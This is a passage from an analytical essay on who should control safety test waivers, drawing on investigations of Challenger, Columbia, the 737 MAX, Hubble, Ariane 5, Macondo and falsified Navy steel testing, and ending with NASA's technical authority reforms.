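Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the discussion took about thirty. Jerald Mason, the senior executive in the room, said they needed to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, who supervised the design of the rocket casings, walked up to the managers and sketched the joint for them again. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the blackened grease. He recalled that no engineer spoke in favour of launching. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four executives, including Lund, made the decision without asking the engineers for their views again.

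They argued that tests had shown an O-ring could lose about three times as much material as on the worst previous flight and still seal, and that the backup ring was in position to seal the joint if the primary ring failed. The second argument was strange, because NASA had ruled in December 1982 that nobody could rely on the backup ring once the joint had begun to flex under pressure.

At about eleven o'clock Kilminster read out the new recommendation, which was to launch. Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody on the line spoke. McDonald kept arguing in person at the launch site, where he also warned about ice on the launch pad and rough seas facing the ships that would recover the boosters. Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, about the ships but did not mention the O-rings. Challenger lifted off the next morning at 11:38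 with its joints at about 31°F (−1°C).

Lund knew the subject well when he changed his mind. He was the vice-president for engineering and had drawn up the charts that recommended waiting. Six months earlier Boisjoly had written to him that a failure in a field joint could kill a crew, and Lund had then set up a task force on the seals. A lack of technical knowledge therefore doesn't explain his reversal, although people often tell this as a story of managers who did not understand engineers.

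Lund attributed the decision to a shift in the burden of proof. Normally Thiokol had to show Marshall that a motor was ready to fly. That evening, he told the Commission, he and his colleagues found themselves trying to prove that it would fail, and they could not. Mason remembered the executives' discussion as calm and rational, but the Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself to accommodate a major customer. Lund's explanation and the Commission's could both be true, since managers who wanted to please a customer would have had a reason to accept an impossible standard of proof.

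Boisjoly told the Commission that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer and then decide. He thought the executives had made the wrong decision, but he accepted that it was theirs to make.

### What the engineers had already accepted

*Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, notes that the Rogers Commission's interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident. The commission held that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous and failed to tell their superiors or act in time. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead that, by following the rules, the engineers and managers who worked on the boosters had gradually come to treat damage to the seals as normal. Each time they found damage, they analysed it, found a reason why it would stay within limits, recorded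 the reason and presented it for review, which set a precedent for the next damage. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

Much of the Commission's evidence supports her. When Marshall's engineers objected to the joint design in the late 1970s, Thiokol's engineers disputed their measurements, and the two groups were still waiting for a test to settle the matter when Challenger flew. In February 1985, after the cold flight, Thiokol told Marshall that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". That August, Thiokol and Marshall told NASA headquarters that it was safe to keep flying if workers checked every joint for leaks at high pressure. Both organisations knew that this check blew holes in the protective putty and that the holes led to O-ring damage. Even Boisjoly had a technical reason for accepting flights in ordinary weather. He explained on the night of the teleconference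 that he thought the seals would hold in the first instants after ignition unless cold slowed them down.

The engineers had also missed the best evidence for their own case. Those at the teleconference looked only at the temperatures of the flights with damaged seals, which showed no obvious pattern. When the Commission included the undamaged flights, it found that damage was more common at lower temperatures.

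| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with seal damage |
|---|---|---|
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged would have been about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the 65°F dividing line was chosen with knowledge of which flights had damage. It would still have been a much better answer to a demand for numbers than "I couldn't quantify it", and it required no new tests. According to the Commission, neither NASA nor Thiokol had done the analysis.

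The House Committee on Science and Technology, which reviewed the Commission's work later in 1986, blamed poor technical decisions made over several years by senior people at NASA and its contractors. It too doubted that poor communication was the root cause.

Vaughan's account does not fit everyone. Some specialists did not come to see the damage as normal, but they were outnumbered, junior or both. In 1977 Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable." Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager and a hydraulics engineer by profession, came to believe that the company should stop shipping motors until it had fixed the seals. When the Commission asked whether he had said so, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

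The claim that specialists would have made a safer decision holds for the evening of 27 January 1986, when Thiokol's engineers would have kept Challenger on the ground. It is weaker for the summer and autumn of 1985, when a specialist with authority over the launch constraint would quite possibly have signed the same six waivers, relying on other specialists' analyses. Much would have depended on whether that specialist was Ray or one of the Thiokol engineers who disputed his figures.

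### Columbia's missing photographs

Columbia's last flight is closer to a case of a waived test, because managers turned down a request for evidence. About 80 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003, a large piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. No camera had a clear view of the impact. Engineers wanted the US military to photograph the wing in orbit, but they never got the pictures. On 1 February, hot gas entered the wing during re-entry and the shuttle broke apart, killing its crew of seven.

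The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight* describes three separate requests for images. On the second day of the flight, the analysts who found the strike on film asked a senior shuttle manager for them. On the sixth day, a contractor's manager, prompted by his own engineers, telephoned another senior shuttle manager with the same request. That day the Debris Assessment Team, the engineers analysing the strike, also agreed that it needed images. Its co-chair, Rodney Rocha, emailed the request to his superiors in the engineering directorate, asking whether they could "petition (beg)" for outside help.

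The first two requests led managers to contact the Department of Defense, which began preparing to take the images. Linda Ham, who chaired the team of managers in charge of the mission, then tried to find out who wanted them. She asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for the images, and each said no. She did not ask the Debris Assessment Team. NASA cancelled its request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham later said she had not known that the assessment team wanted pictures.

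Ham and other managers said that turning the shuttle to face a camera would interrupt the science experiments, that earlier images had been poor, and that nobody could do anything about any damage the pictures showed. The Board found that no one in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance needed to know what the military's cameras could do, and that no one had tried to find out what the images would cost or how good they would be.

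Several of the engineers took the cancellation as a final answer to their own request. A manager at United Space Alliance, the contractor that operated the shuttle, had told the team's other co-chair that NASA would seek images only if there was a "mandatory need". The Board later asked team members what that phrase meant, and most of them shrugged. The engineers had to show that the damage was bad before they could get the images they needed to assess it. Lund had faced much the same demand in 1986, but he had some evidence of past leaks at low temperature.

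Rocha drafted an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He printed it and showed it to a colleague but did not send it, because he did not want to bypass the chain of command. The next day an official in mission operations offered to pursue the images through her own department, but he declined because he thought the programme's managers would have to agree anyway. The team considered adding a slide about the images to its final briefing but dropped the idea.

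These specialists knew that they could not rule out the danger. Their computer model, Crater, predicted that the foam would have gone through the heat-resistant tiles. The engineers discounted this, partly because the model usually overestimated damage and did not account for the tiles' tougher lower layer. But they were using it on a piece of debris at least 400 times larger than those it had been built to handle, and the engineer who ran it had used it only twice before. The team relied on old tests with ice to assess the carbon panels along the front edge of the wing. Those tests suggested that an impact at more than 15 degrees would break through. In one scenario the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees, but the team reasoned that foam, being less dense than ice, would probably not penetrate. The investigation later concluded that the foam had broken one of these panels.

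On the ninth day the team reported that its analysis did not show a threat to the flight, but stressed how uncertain the analysis was. An official then summarised the result aloud for Ham's team, without the engineers' charts. Engineers at the first briefing thought managers had heard the conclusion but not the uncertainties. That criticism seems fair, although the conclusion did come from the specialists.

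The managers had also consulted a specialist, Calvin Schomburg, an engineer they considered an expert on the shuttle's heat protection. He told them that the strike was a maintenance matter and that they did not need images. The Board noted that he knew about tiles, not carbon panels, and that neither he nor the managers distinguished carefully between the two. NASA's most senior safety official heard about a possible request for images and deferred to the shuttle's management.

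The Debris Assessment Team would have ordered the photographs if it had had the authority. It is less clear that this would have saved the crew. In a study for the Board after the accident, NASA judged that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been feasible but very difficult, and only if the damage had been discovered early in the flight. A repair in orbit looked riskier. So the managers were too pessimistic when they concluded, without any study, that nothing could be done.

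The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) lists schedule pressure among the organisational causes of the accident, along with years of tight budgets and a habit of treating past success as evidence of safety. The best document on schedule pressure is an email that Ham wrote during the flight. Foam had also come off on a mission the previous autumn, and she told her superior that the official justification for flying after that "was lousy then and still is". The Board inferred that she was already thinking about the next launch, which NASA might have to delay if the justification proved unsound. That could in turn have delayed the International Space Station. The email is good evidence of what she was paying attention to, but weaker evidence that she refused the images to protect the next launch, since the schedule problem she actually mentioned was lost time for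 experiments.

The Board also found that the shuttle programme decided for itself how much safety and engineering oversight it needed, and paid for that oversight from safety offices that depended on the money. One safety official at the Johnson Space Center worked for the centre, the programme and headquarters at once, and had to independently assess his own work. The programme's list of critical items covered 5,396 hazards. For 4,222 of them, a failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and 3,233 of those had waivers. More than a third of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. The Board wanted an independent technical authority to control such waivers, because a programme manager has to weigh cost and schedule against safety.

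These numbers are better evidence about waivers than the story of the photographs is. Nobody waived a requirement to photograph the wing, because no such requirement existed. Without one, Ham's question meant in practice that the engineers had to justify running the test, while she didn't have to justify leaving it out.

### The 737 MAX and the rudder cable

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times a single faulty sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, a September 2020 report by the majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, accused managers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, of overruling the agency's own technical specialists at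 Boeing's urging.

One dispute over the MAX concerned the cable that moves the rudder. When a jet engine bursts, pieces of its spinning discs can fly out with enough force to cut through an aircraft's structure. US rules require designers to minimise this hazard. The FAA expanded its guidance in 1997, after a 1989 crash at Sioux City, Iowa, in which engine fragments disabled an airliner's controls. The MAX had new, larger engines but kept the rudder cable arrangement of earlier 737s, and an engine fragment could cut the cable.

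During certification, FAA specialists objected that Boeing had not done enough to protect the cable. Boeing replied that a redesign would be impractical and pointed to the older models' long service record. The specialists were not persuaded, but their managers accepted Boeing's position. The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017 without the redesign.

This is an override in the strict sense, because the specialists had put their disagreement on record and the managers knew about it. Both sides were technically trained, and they disagreed about what "minimise" requires. A manager could reasonably think that an engine burst was so rare, and a fragment from it so unlikely to hit the controls, that the risk did not justify redesigning a system that had flown for decades. It was just as reasonable for a specialist to answer that the FAA had changed its guidance because of the damage a rare burst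 had done at Sioux City.

The FAA responded to the House staff's findings in general terms and did not say whether the managers were right about the cable. It said it looked forward to working with the committee on improvements and was already acting on what it had learned from its own and independent reviews.

The rudder cable played no part in either crash, so an FAA specialist with an absolute veto could have forced Boeing to protect it and both aircraft would still have crashed. On MCAS, the House staff described specialists who lacked the facts rather than ones who were overruled. Boeing had made the software considerably more powerful late in development, and key FAA engineers did not know. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this either.

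### What an accident inquiry doesn't count

All this evidence comes from investigations of fatal accidents. Investigators look for warnings that came before an accident and usually find some, but they have no reason to look for similar warnings before flights that landed safely.

Suppose an industry makes 1,000 releases, managers overrule every objection, and three releases end in accidents. Specialists had objected to two of those three.

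| | Few objections | Many objections |
|---|---|---|
| Releases to which specialists objected | 100 | 500 |
| Accidents among them | 2 | 2 |
| Accidents among the other releases | 1 | 1 |
| Delays per accident avoided, if objections always prevail | 50 | 250 |

An inquiry into the three accidents would find in both columns that managers had overruled specialists in two cases out of three, but the right policy could still differ between the columns. In the test-value example, a delay costs $4 million and avoiding an accident saves $500 million, so one avoided accident covers the cost of 125 delays. At those figures, giving way to every objection is worth the cost in the first column but not in the second. This calculation assumes that each delay would have led someone to find and fix the fault, which favors the specialists' case, and its figure for the loss from an accident might be far too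 low.

The inquiries do record a few objections that were overruled without causing an accident, which usually go uncounted. On the morning of Challenger's launch, Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told NASA that it could not assure a safe flight because of ice on the launch pad. NASA's engineers had calculated that falling ice would miss the vehicle, and the managers went ahead. The Rogers Commission found that the ice did not cause the accident. It also found Rockwell's advice too ambiguous to count as a recommendation against launching, but still called the decision to launch in those conditions questionable. If the O-rings had held, hardly anyone would now know of Rockwell's concern. Similarly, the objection to the MAX's rudder cable became public only because the plane crashed for another reason. The shuttle also returned safely from all six flights for which Mulloy waived his constraint.

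Those objections may still have been right, because a flight can land safely even if it was too dangerous to attempt. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, made this point when he compared the shuttle's record with Russian roulette. But three or four examples are too few to estimate how often overruled specialists turn out to be right.

Hindsight is a separate problem. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how a historical episode ended rate that ending as more likely than people who read the same account without it, even when told to ignore what they know. Witnesses at an inquiry also know the outcome, and they have reputations to protect. William Lucas, Marshall's director, told the Commission that he would have objected to the launch if he had known how strongly Thiokol's engineers opposed it. But he also said that he had heard before the launch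 that some people at Thiokol had recommended waiting for 53°F, and he had not passed that on. A fuller account might have changed his mind, but his testimony after seven deaths is weak evidence that it would have.

Documents from before an accident, such as Boisjoly's warning of July 1985 and Rocha's emails, are more reliable because hindsight could not have shaped them. But investigators pick them out of thousands of pages knowing which part failed. Mulloy was reading about many problems at once, and one NASA official recalled considering the boosters among the least worrying parts of the shuttle.

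### Stopping a launch and approving one

Despite these limits, the inquiries suggest that specialists should have the right to veto a decision or demand a test. A veto held by Boisjoly or Thompson, one that Thiokol's executives could not talk them out of or use on their behalf, would have kept Challenger on the ground on 28 January. Authority to order photographs would have given the Debris Assessment Team its evidence. The case for letting specialists grant waivers alone is much weaker, because engineers helped to write the justifications for flying with damaged O-rings, and Columbia's engineers reported that they had found no threat to the flight.

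The record also supports two changes that would leave the final decision with a manager. The first is to agree in advance that whoever wants to proceed must show that it is safe. The second is to send recorded objections to someone above the manager whose schedule is at stake. Aldrich, his superior and the launch director all told the Commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Neither change would have helped the FAA's engineers with MCAS, because Boeing had not told them enough to object.

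The inquiries cannot show how many safe launches a specialist veto would have delayed. Estimating that number would require a record of every overruled objection, including those after which nothing went wrong.

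## When specialists themselves waive or dismiss tests

A specialist with the final sign-off can waive a test as well as insist on one. Giving specialists that power alone raises four concerns. People with the same training can all make the same mistake. A close-knit team can discount outside evidence or keep its doubts to itself. Someone responsible for one component may not see the expense or new risks a decision creates elsewhere. And when the product fails, somebody else usually has to answer for it. Investigators have documented all of these problems in cases involving a space telescope, a rocket, an oil well and submarine hull steel.

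### One trusted instrument

NASA launched the Hubble Space Telescope in April 1990 and found within two months that it would not focus properly. An investigating board under Lew Allen, director of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, traced the fault to the main mirror, which Perkin-Elmer had finished polishing in 1981. NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990) states that the error in the mirror's shape was ten times the permitted tolerance.

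Hubble's mirror was hard to test because its surface is not part of a sphere. Opticians look at such a mirror through a null corrector, a set of small lenses or mirrors that makes a correctly shaped surface look spherical, and polish until the distortion disappears. If the null corrector is wrong, they will polish the mirror accurately into the wrong shape. In Perkin-Elmer's new "reflective" null corrector, one lens was 1.3 millimetres out of place. Most likely, someone setting the distance meant to bounce a light beam off the end of a measuring rod but bounced it off the rod's cap, where a patch of dull coating had flaked away. The adjusting screws then couldn't move the lens far enough, so the team added spacers. A NASA representative remembered approving a formal review of the spacers, but the Allen board found no record of one.

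Perkin-Elmer had two other instruments that could reveal the mistake, and both did. The mirror's error was about 0.4 of a wavelength of red laser light, the unit used for the figures below.

| Instrument | Accuracy | Result | How Perkin-Elmer treated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective null corrector | 0.01 by design, but wrongly assembled | Mirror almost perfect | Trusted it |
| Inverse null corrector, which imitates a perfect mirror | 0.14 | Clear error | Blamed the instrument's own lens spacing |
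| Refractive null corrector, made only of lenses | 0.02 | Clear error | Considered it too imprecise |

The opticians trusted only the reflective corrector because they needed an accuracy of about 0.01 and believed no other instrument could deliver it. When a cruder instrument gave a different result, they blamed the cruder instrument. That is sensible when the difference is small, but one of the cruder instruments was accurate to 0.14 and showed a discrepancy about three times as large, and the refractive corrector was accurate to a twentieth of the error. These accuracy figures come from the Allen board's own analysis, because Perkin-Elmer had never independently checked the refractive corrector's accuracy. The company called the reflective corrector "certified" and the others "uncertified" without defining either term, and the board found no certification documents.

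The same demand for precision discouraged simpler tests. A full-accuracy test of the assembled telescope would have cost about as much as the telescope assembly, since it might have required two more mirrors at least as large as Hubble's. The people in charge thought a less precise test would be meaningless, although a crude one would have caught an error this big. Late in the project, an advisory group recommended simple checks for a gross mistake, but nobody seriously considered them. The board attributed this mainly to a complete lack of concern that such a mistake was possible, and secondarily to cost and schedule.

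The conflicting readings deeply worried some of the staff who worked on the mirror. Their concerns reached the head of measurement and the division manager but went no further. According to Allen, senior personnel had attributed the readings to faulty test equipment (Los Angeles Times, 1990). The division also assembled the correctors in a room with a coded lock, and quality-assurance staff from Perkin-Elmer and NASA did not know that the reflective corrector existed until it was in the test chamber.

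Outside review by people with optical expertise could have changed the result. The board thought that the designer of the null correctors, who worked elsewhere in the company, would probably not have dismissed the readings. Members of Perkin-Elmer's technical advisory group knew that earlier telescopes of this type had often had the same distortion. Eastman Kodak had made a backup mirror using entirely different test equipment, so NASA could have compared the two firms' methods. The quality-assurance staff were not optical experts and could not have recognised a bad reading. NASA's project managers had accepted the plan to rely on one instrument, and NASA's report found that they lacked the expertise to monitor the optical work critically. Hubble is therefore strong evidence against letting a closed group of specialists work without outside review, but it does little to support giving the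 decision to a non-specialist manager.

### A new rocket and an old flight path

On 4 June 1996 Ariane 5, a new European rocket, veered off course about 37 seconds into its first flight and broke up. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) attributes the failure to software in the rocket's guidance unit, which the project had taken almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One routine, which served no purpose after lift-off, calculated a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and had to store it in a space that could hold nothing larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the number did not fit, and the unit shut down as its specification required. The backup unit, which ran the same software, had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier.

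A ground test that fed the unit signals from Ariane 5's planned flight would have exposed the fault. The supplier ran no such test because the project partners had "jointly agreed" to leave the new trajectory out of the unit's specification. Partners at several contractual levels also chose together which calculations to protect against this kind of overflow. They identified seven variables at risk but protected only four, to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They left the other three unprotected because they reasoned that physical limits or a wide safety margin would keep the values small, which was true for Ariane 4. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data, and there was so much documentation that outside reviewers were unlikely to find the justification.

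The project could also have caught the fault in its simulations of the whole flight. It originally planned to connect the real guidance units to the simulator and feed them artificial signals, but in 1992 it switched to software models of the units. It argued that the units had already passed their own tests, that the artificial signals were too imprecise for judging the navigation software, and that only a model could imitate a broken unit. The simulator also ran in steps of six milliseconds while the units ran in steps of one, which would complicate the connection and might reduce precision further.

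The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board considered these arguments technically valid. They are good reasons to doubt that the simulator could measure how precisely the rocket would steer, but they have little bearing on whether the guidance unit would keep running in this rocket at all, which a rough simulation could have settled. The opticians at Perkin-Elmer had made much the same mistake when they rejected a rough check because it wasn't precise enough to replace a fine measurement. The Ariane board would have given up some accuracy to test the real equipment.

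Of the four cases, this is the best evidence that specialists can be wrong as a group. Many people agreed, they had respectable reasons, and reviews that included external experts missed the problem. But the board didn't name any of the people who agreed, and "project partners" may well include managers, so the case is stronger evidence of a shared technical error than of specialists deciding alone.

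### The cement log at Macondo

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst out of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico, and explosions on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon killed 11 people. The cement at the bottom of the well had failed to seal off the oil and gas. A crew that could have examined part of the cement had left by helicopter that morning.

The crew had come to run a cement evaluation log. Technicians lower a tool into the well to send out bursts of sound and record how the steel casing reverberates, which depends on whether there is solid cement behind it. BP had ordered the log from Schlumberger, an oilfield contractor, for about $128,000. The *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) of the US national commission on the spill describes how BP decided not to run it.

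BP's drilling engineers had written the criteria five days earlier. Mark Hafle, a senior drilling engineer, drew up a decision tree based mainly on whether the well lost fluid while the crew pumped the cement. His colleague Brian Morel circulated a plan that required the log only if the crew saw no fluid returning to the surface, or no rise in pump pressure as the cement turned upward around the casing. On a conference call at 7:30 a.m. on 20 April, BP concluded that the job had gone well and sent the Schlumberger crew home, which probably saved about eight hours of rig time.

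Formally, nobody waived the test, because the condition for running it had not been met. But the condition was weak. Returning fluid shows that the cement has not leaked into the surrounding rock, but it gives little or no information about where the cement has gone or whether mud has contaminated it or left channels in it. The pressure rose by only about 100 pounds per square inch, and one expert called a signal of that size nearly unreadable.

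BP's own engineering rule was stricter and required 1,000 feet of cement above any zone that could leak, or 100 feet if the team confirmed the height with a proven technique such as this log. The Macondo team planned for about 500 feet, the minimum under US regulations, so BP's rule required a log at some point. However, the passage the report quotes sets no deadline, and operators usually run these logs later, when they prepare a well for production.

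In June 2010 a letter to BP from the U.S. Congress (2010) quoted an independent expert who called the decision not to run the log "horribly negligent". The *Chief Counsel's Report* was milder, finding that most operators would not have run the log at that stage. But it found that BP should have run it or dealt with the risk in some other way, because the cement job was unusually delicate and BP's next steps would leave that cement as the only barrier in the well.

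The log might not have prevented the blowout. The tool cannot examine cement in the shoe track, the lowest stretch of the casing, and the commission's investigators thought the oil and gas probably came up that way. It also works best on fully hardened cement. Cement can take more than 48 hours to harden fully, and the Macondo cement was only hours old. But the log could have revealed channels in the cement around the casing. If that cement had held, the failure in the shoe track would not have mattered.

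Even a small chance of preventing the disaster would have justified the cost of the log. If the rig cost $1 million a day, the log and eight hours of rig time would have cost about $460,000. Against a loss of $500 million, the invented figure used earlier for a pathogen fault, the log was worth running if it had better than about a 1 in 1,100 chance of preventing the disaster. Waiting two days for the cement to harden would have raised the cost to about $2.5 million and the break-even chance to about 1 in 200. These figures leave out the cost of repairing sound cement after a false alarm.

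The specialists who knew most about cement did not write the criteria. Halliburton did the cementing, and its engineer Jesse Gagliano was present when BP discussed when to run the log. He later testified that he would have recommended one, because BP was using fewer of the devices that hold the casing in the middle of the hole, but he did not say so at the time. He explained that Halliburton does not recommend such logs and that he "was never asked".

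### A private waiver for submarine steel

From 1985 to 2017, Elaine Thomas, director of metallurgy at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified the results of strength and toughness tests on steel castings for US Navy submarine hulls. The Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022) reports that she falsified results for more than 240 productions of steel, about half of what the foundry made for the Navy. She pleaded guilty to fraud, and a judge sentenced her to two and a half years in prison.

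The Associated Press (2020), citing the criminal complaint, reported that many of the false results were for toughness tests at −100°F (−73°C). Thomas told investigators that she had changed some failing results to passes because she thought it was "stupid" to test at that temperature. But steel that bends when warm can become brittle when cold. The Australian Department of Defence's *Steel used in Navy builds put through extreme tests* (2022) describes scientists who cool samples of naval steel to −85°C to find the point where this happens, because a warship's metal has to stay ductile in all conditions, including a collision. This explains why a navy might test steel at temperatures far colder than any sea, though not why the US Navy chose −100°F.

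Thomas might have been right that testing at −100°F was stricter than necessary. Prosecutors did not allege that any hull had failed, and her lawyer argued that the Navy's later checks showed she had put no sailor at risk. Those checks covered 30 submarines, took 50,000 hours of engineering work and cost nearly $14 million, and the Navy still has to monitor some of the parts. If she had openly asked for a waiver, the Navy's engineers could have defended or changed the requirement. The judge called her offense "a crime of pride and ego" by someone who thought she knew better than the people who set the standards.

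The case is weaker evidence about honest specialists who are openly authorized to waive tests, because it concerns fraud. Managers also commit this kind of fraud. At SPI, another metal supplier, the Department of Justice found two schemes to alter failing test results, one led by a plant manager and the other by the supervisor of the testing laboratory.

### Deadlines and second opinions

Defenders of specialist control can reply that cost and schedule pressure kept most of these people from freely using their judgement. The Hubble case supports this. The estimated cost of Perkin-Elmer's contract had risen several-fold, the programme faced cancellation, and the company abandoned its final review of the mirror data and reassigned the team to save money. At Macondo rig time was expensive, but the report does not establish that saving eight hours was the deciding factor. The reasons given for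 leaving Ariane 5's real guidance units out of the simulations do not include cost or schedule. Thomas's defence lawyer blamed "a number of work pressures", but also pointed out that she had gained no money.

Pressure does not fully explain even the Hubble case. The opticians had a technical reason for discounting the two instruments, and they might well have found it just as convincing with another year to work. Specialists with final sign-off would still face budgets and deadlines, so blaming pressure is really an argument for giving them more independence.

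The other reply is that a second specialist would have caught the error. In the steel case one did, but only after 32 years of falsification. KNKX's *Metallurgist from Auburn gets 2.5 years for faking tests on Navy sub* (2022) reports that a metallurgist in training to replace Thomas noticed suspicious results in 2017 and told the company. According to the Department of Justice's *Former metallurgist lab director pleads guilty to major fraud on USA*, there is no evidence that managers knew before then. After they found out, Bradken, which owned the foundry, reported the discrepancies to the Navy but misleadingly suggested that they were not fraud, according to the Department's *Bradken Inc. pays $10.8 million to settle False Claims Act allegations* (2020). The company later created posts to oversee laboratory testing and installed a records system with controls against tampering.

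Second opinions helped less in other cases. Hubble staff were already worried but had no way to get their readings to anyone outside the division. At Macondo, Gagliano said nothing during the discussion, and a BP engineer from another team didn't ask why there was no log until the day of the blowout. Ariane 5's outside reviewers accepted the same assumption as everyone else.

Adding reviewers helps less when they all share a mistaken assumption. Suppose each reviewer has a 40% chance of missing a fault. If their mistakes are unrelated, two reviewers will both miss it 16% of the time. If half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared assumption, two reviewers will both miss it 25% of the time, and ten will all miss it 20% of the time. A reviewer with a different instrument or a fresh calculation is more useful than several who reread the same file. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board recommended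 reviewers from outside the project for this reason, and wanted them to examine the substance of an argument, not merely confirm that someone had done the checks.

### Who sees the whole, and who answers for it

Macondo is the best evidence for the claim that specialists overlook risks outside their own concern. BP's engineers concentrated on the danger of losing fluid into weak rock. To reduce that danger, they pumped less cement, pumped it more slowly and circulated less mud beforehand, but each step made the cement more likely to fail. The *Chief Counsel's Report* lists a dozen risk factors and finds no sign that any one person on BP's team ever identified them all. That includes the managers, who are supposed to be given the decision because they have a broader view.

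Specialists can also take responsibility for only their own part of a project, and truthfully say they did it, even when the project goes wrong. Perkin-Elmer's opticians matched the mirror to their template more closely than the contract demanded. Ariane 5's supplier built the guidance unit to the specification it received. After the blowout, a Halliburton employee who had reported complete satisfaction with the cement job said it had been "successful on the surface", and that he could not be sure about the bottom of the well. Halliburton maintained that BP, as the operator, had to judge what the indicators meant.

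A manager responsible for the whole product has a reason to ask whether the parts work together, but NASA's acceptance of the single-instrument plan shows that this isn't enough. Still, some useful questions require little expertise. A manager with no optical training could have asked Perkin-Elmer why two of the three instruments disagreed with the one it trusted. No manager at NASA asked, because the readings never left the division.

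Specialists can also be held accountable. Thomas went to prison, and the foundry's owner paid $10.9 million. The risk of punishment did not deter her for 32 years, perhaps because she didn't expect anyone to check.

### Do specialists ask for too much testing?

Another complaint is that specialists, left to themselves, would test endlessly. This is reasonable in theory, because a test lead bears none of the consequences of delay. In the squared-error comparison, though, a specialist had to be extremely overcautious before an uninformed manager became the better person to sign off. There is little evidence on whether real specialists are that cautious.

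In all four cases, there were too few tests or the specialists ignored the results, but people investigating failures have no reason to count needless tests.

The nearest thing to direct evidence is an email from John Guide, who led BP's Macondo well team. Three days before the blowout, he complained to his supervisor that a "huge level of paranoia from engineering leadership is driving chaos". He was writing about last-minute changes, including 15 extra devices for centring the casing, not about the log. Investigators could not establish whether the extra devices would have made a difference. The email is good evidence that a manager thought the engineers were overdoing it, but it is no evidence that they were. The finding that most operators would not have run the log at that stage is a little stronger. It suggests that an engineer who demanded one on every well would have been asking for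 more than the industry thought worthwhile, though industry custom can also be wrong.

A record of clean results does not prove that specialists overtest either. In the earlier test-value example, a test that was worth its cost would find a real fault in only 1.2% of releases (60% of the 2% that had one). It would have about a 55% chance of finding none in 50 releases, which would give a head of product an apparently strong case for dropping it. To show that specialists overtest, a company would have to record what each test cost, what it found, and what later happened to products that went without it.

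Which conditions are tested may also matter more than the total amount of testing. Ariane 5's supplier tested the guidance unit in environmental conditions harsher than the rocket would meet, but never tested it on the rocket's flight path.

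## Technical authorities outside the project: NASA, the US Navy and British military aviation

An organisation can split the decision by leaving the project to its manager and giving control of the technical rules to specialists whom that manager doesn't pay, promote or command. NASA, the US Navy's submarine programme and British military aviation each do a version of this, but they give the manager different shares of the decision.

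### The Columbia board's proposal

After the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA set up an independent "Technical Engineering Authority" (*Recommendations*, R7.5-1). The authority would write the shuttle's technical standards and be the only body that could waive them. It would also run the hazard-reporting system, decide which events counted as anomalies, and verify for itself that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

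The power to decide what counts as an anomaly matters because that decision comes before any waiver. A project that can classify repeated damage as ordinary wear can fly with it without asking anyone for permission.

The authority the Board proposed could have granted waivers as well as blocked them, which would remove schedule pressure from the decision. It would do little when specialists share a mistaken assumption, as many of the engineers who worked on Challenger's O-rings did. A companion recommendation, R7.5-2, put the shuttle's safety staff under the headquarters safety office, with its own funding for their work. They would provide a second opinion on waivers, but their approval would not be required.

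### Forty-four warrants

NASA's first version of technical authority closely followed the Board's recommendations. The administrator made the chief engineer the agency's technical authority. The chief engineer then issued warrants to named experts, each covering a system, such as shuttle propulsion, or a discipline, such as thermal analysis. Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005) reported that Rex Geveden, the chief engineer, had delegated his authority to 44 people. They could make technical decisions without his consent, and their funding came from accounts separate from the projects'.

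The Return to Flight Task Group (2005), which NASA chartered to check its response to the accident independently, judged that this arrangement met the Board's intent because the new authority had no budget or schedule to protect when someone requested a waiver. But the arrangement was still new, and by the following year NASA was replacing it.

Individuals held the warrants and formed a network alongside the ordinary engineering departments. NASA wanted to build up expertise in those departments and make each one clearly responsible for the technical requirements in its discipline. Michael Griffin, who became administrator in 2005, also objected that some engineering and safety staff had come to believe they owned every requirement, including what a mission had to achieve. In 2006 he told them they did not.

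Griffin wanted three separate certifications before a flight. The technical authority would certify that the requirements were good enough for safe operation, the programme manager that the spacecraft met them, and the safety staff that the manager had complied. NASA made the change for reasons of clarity and competence, not because a warrant holder had made a bad decision.

### A waiver request under the present rules

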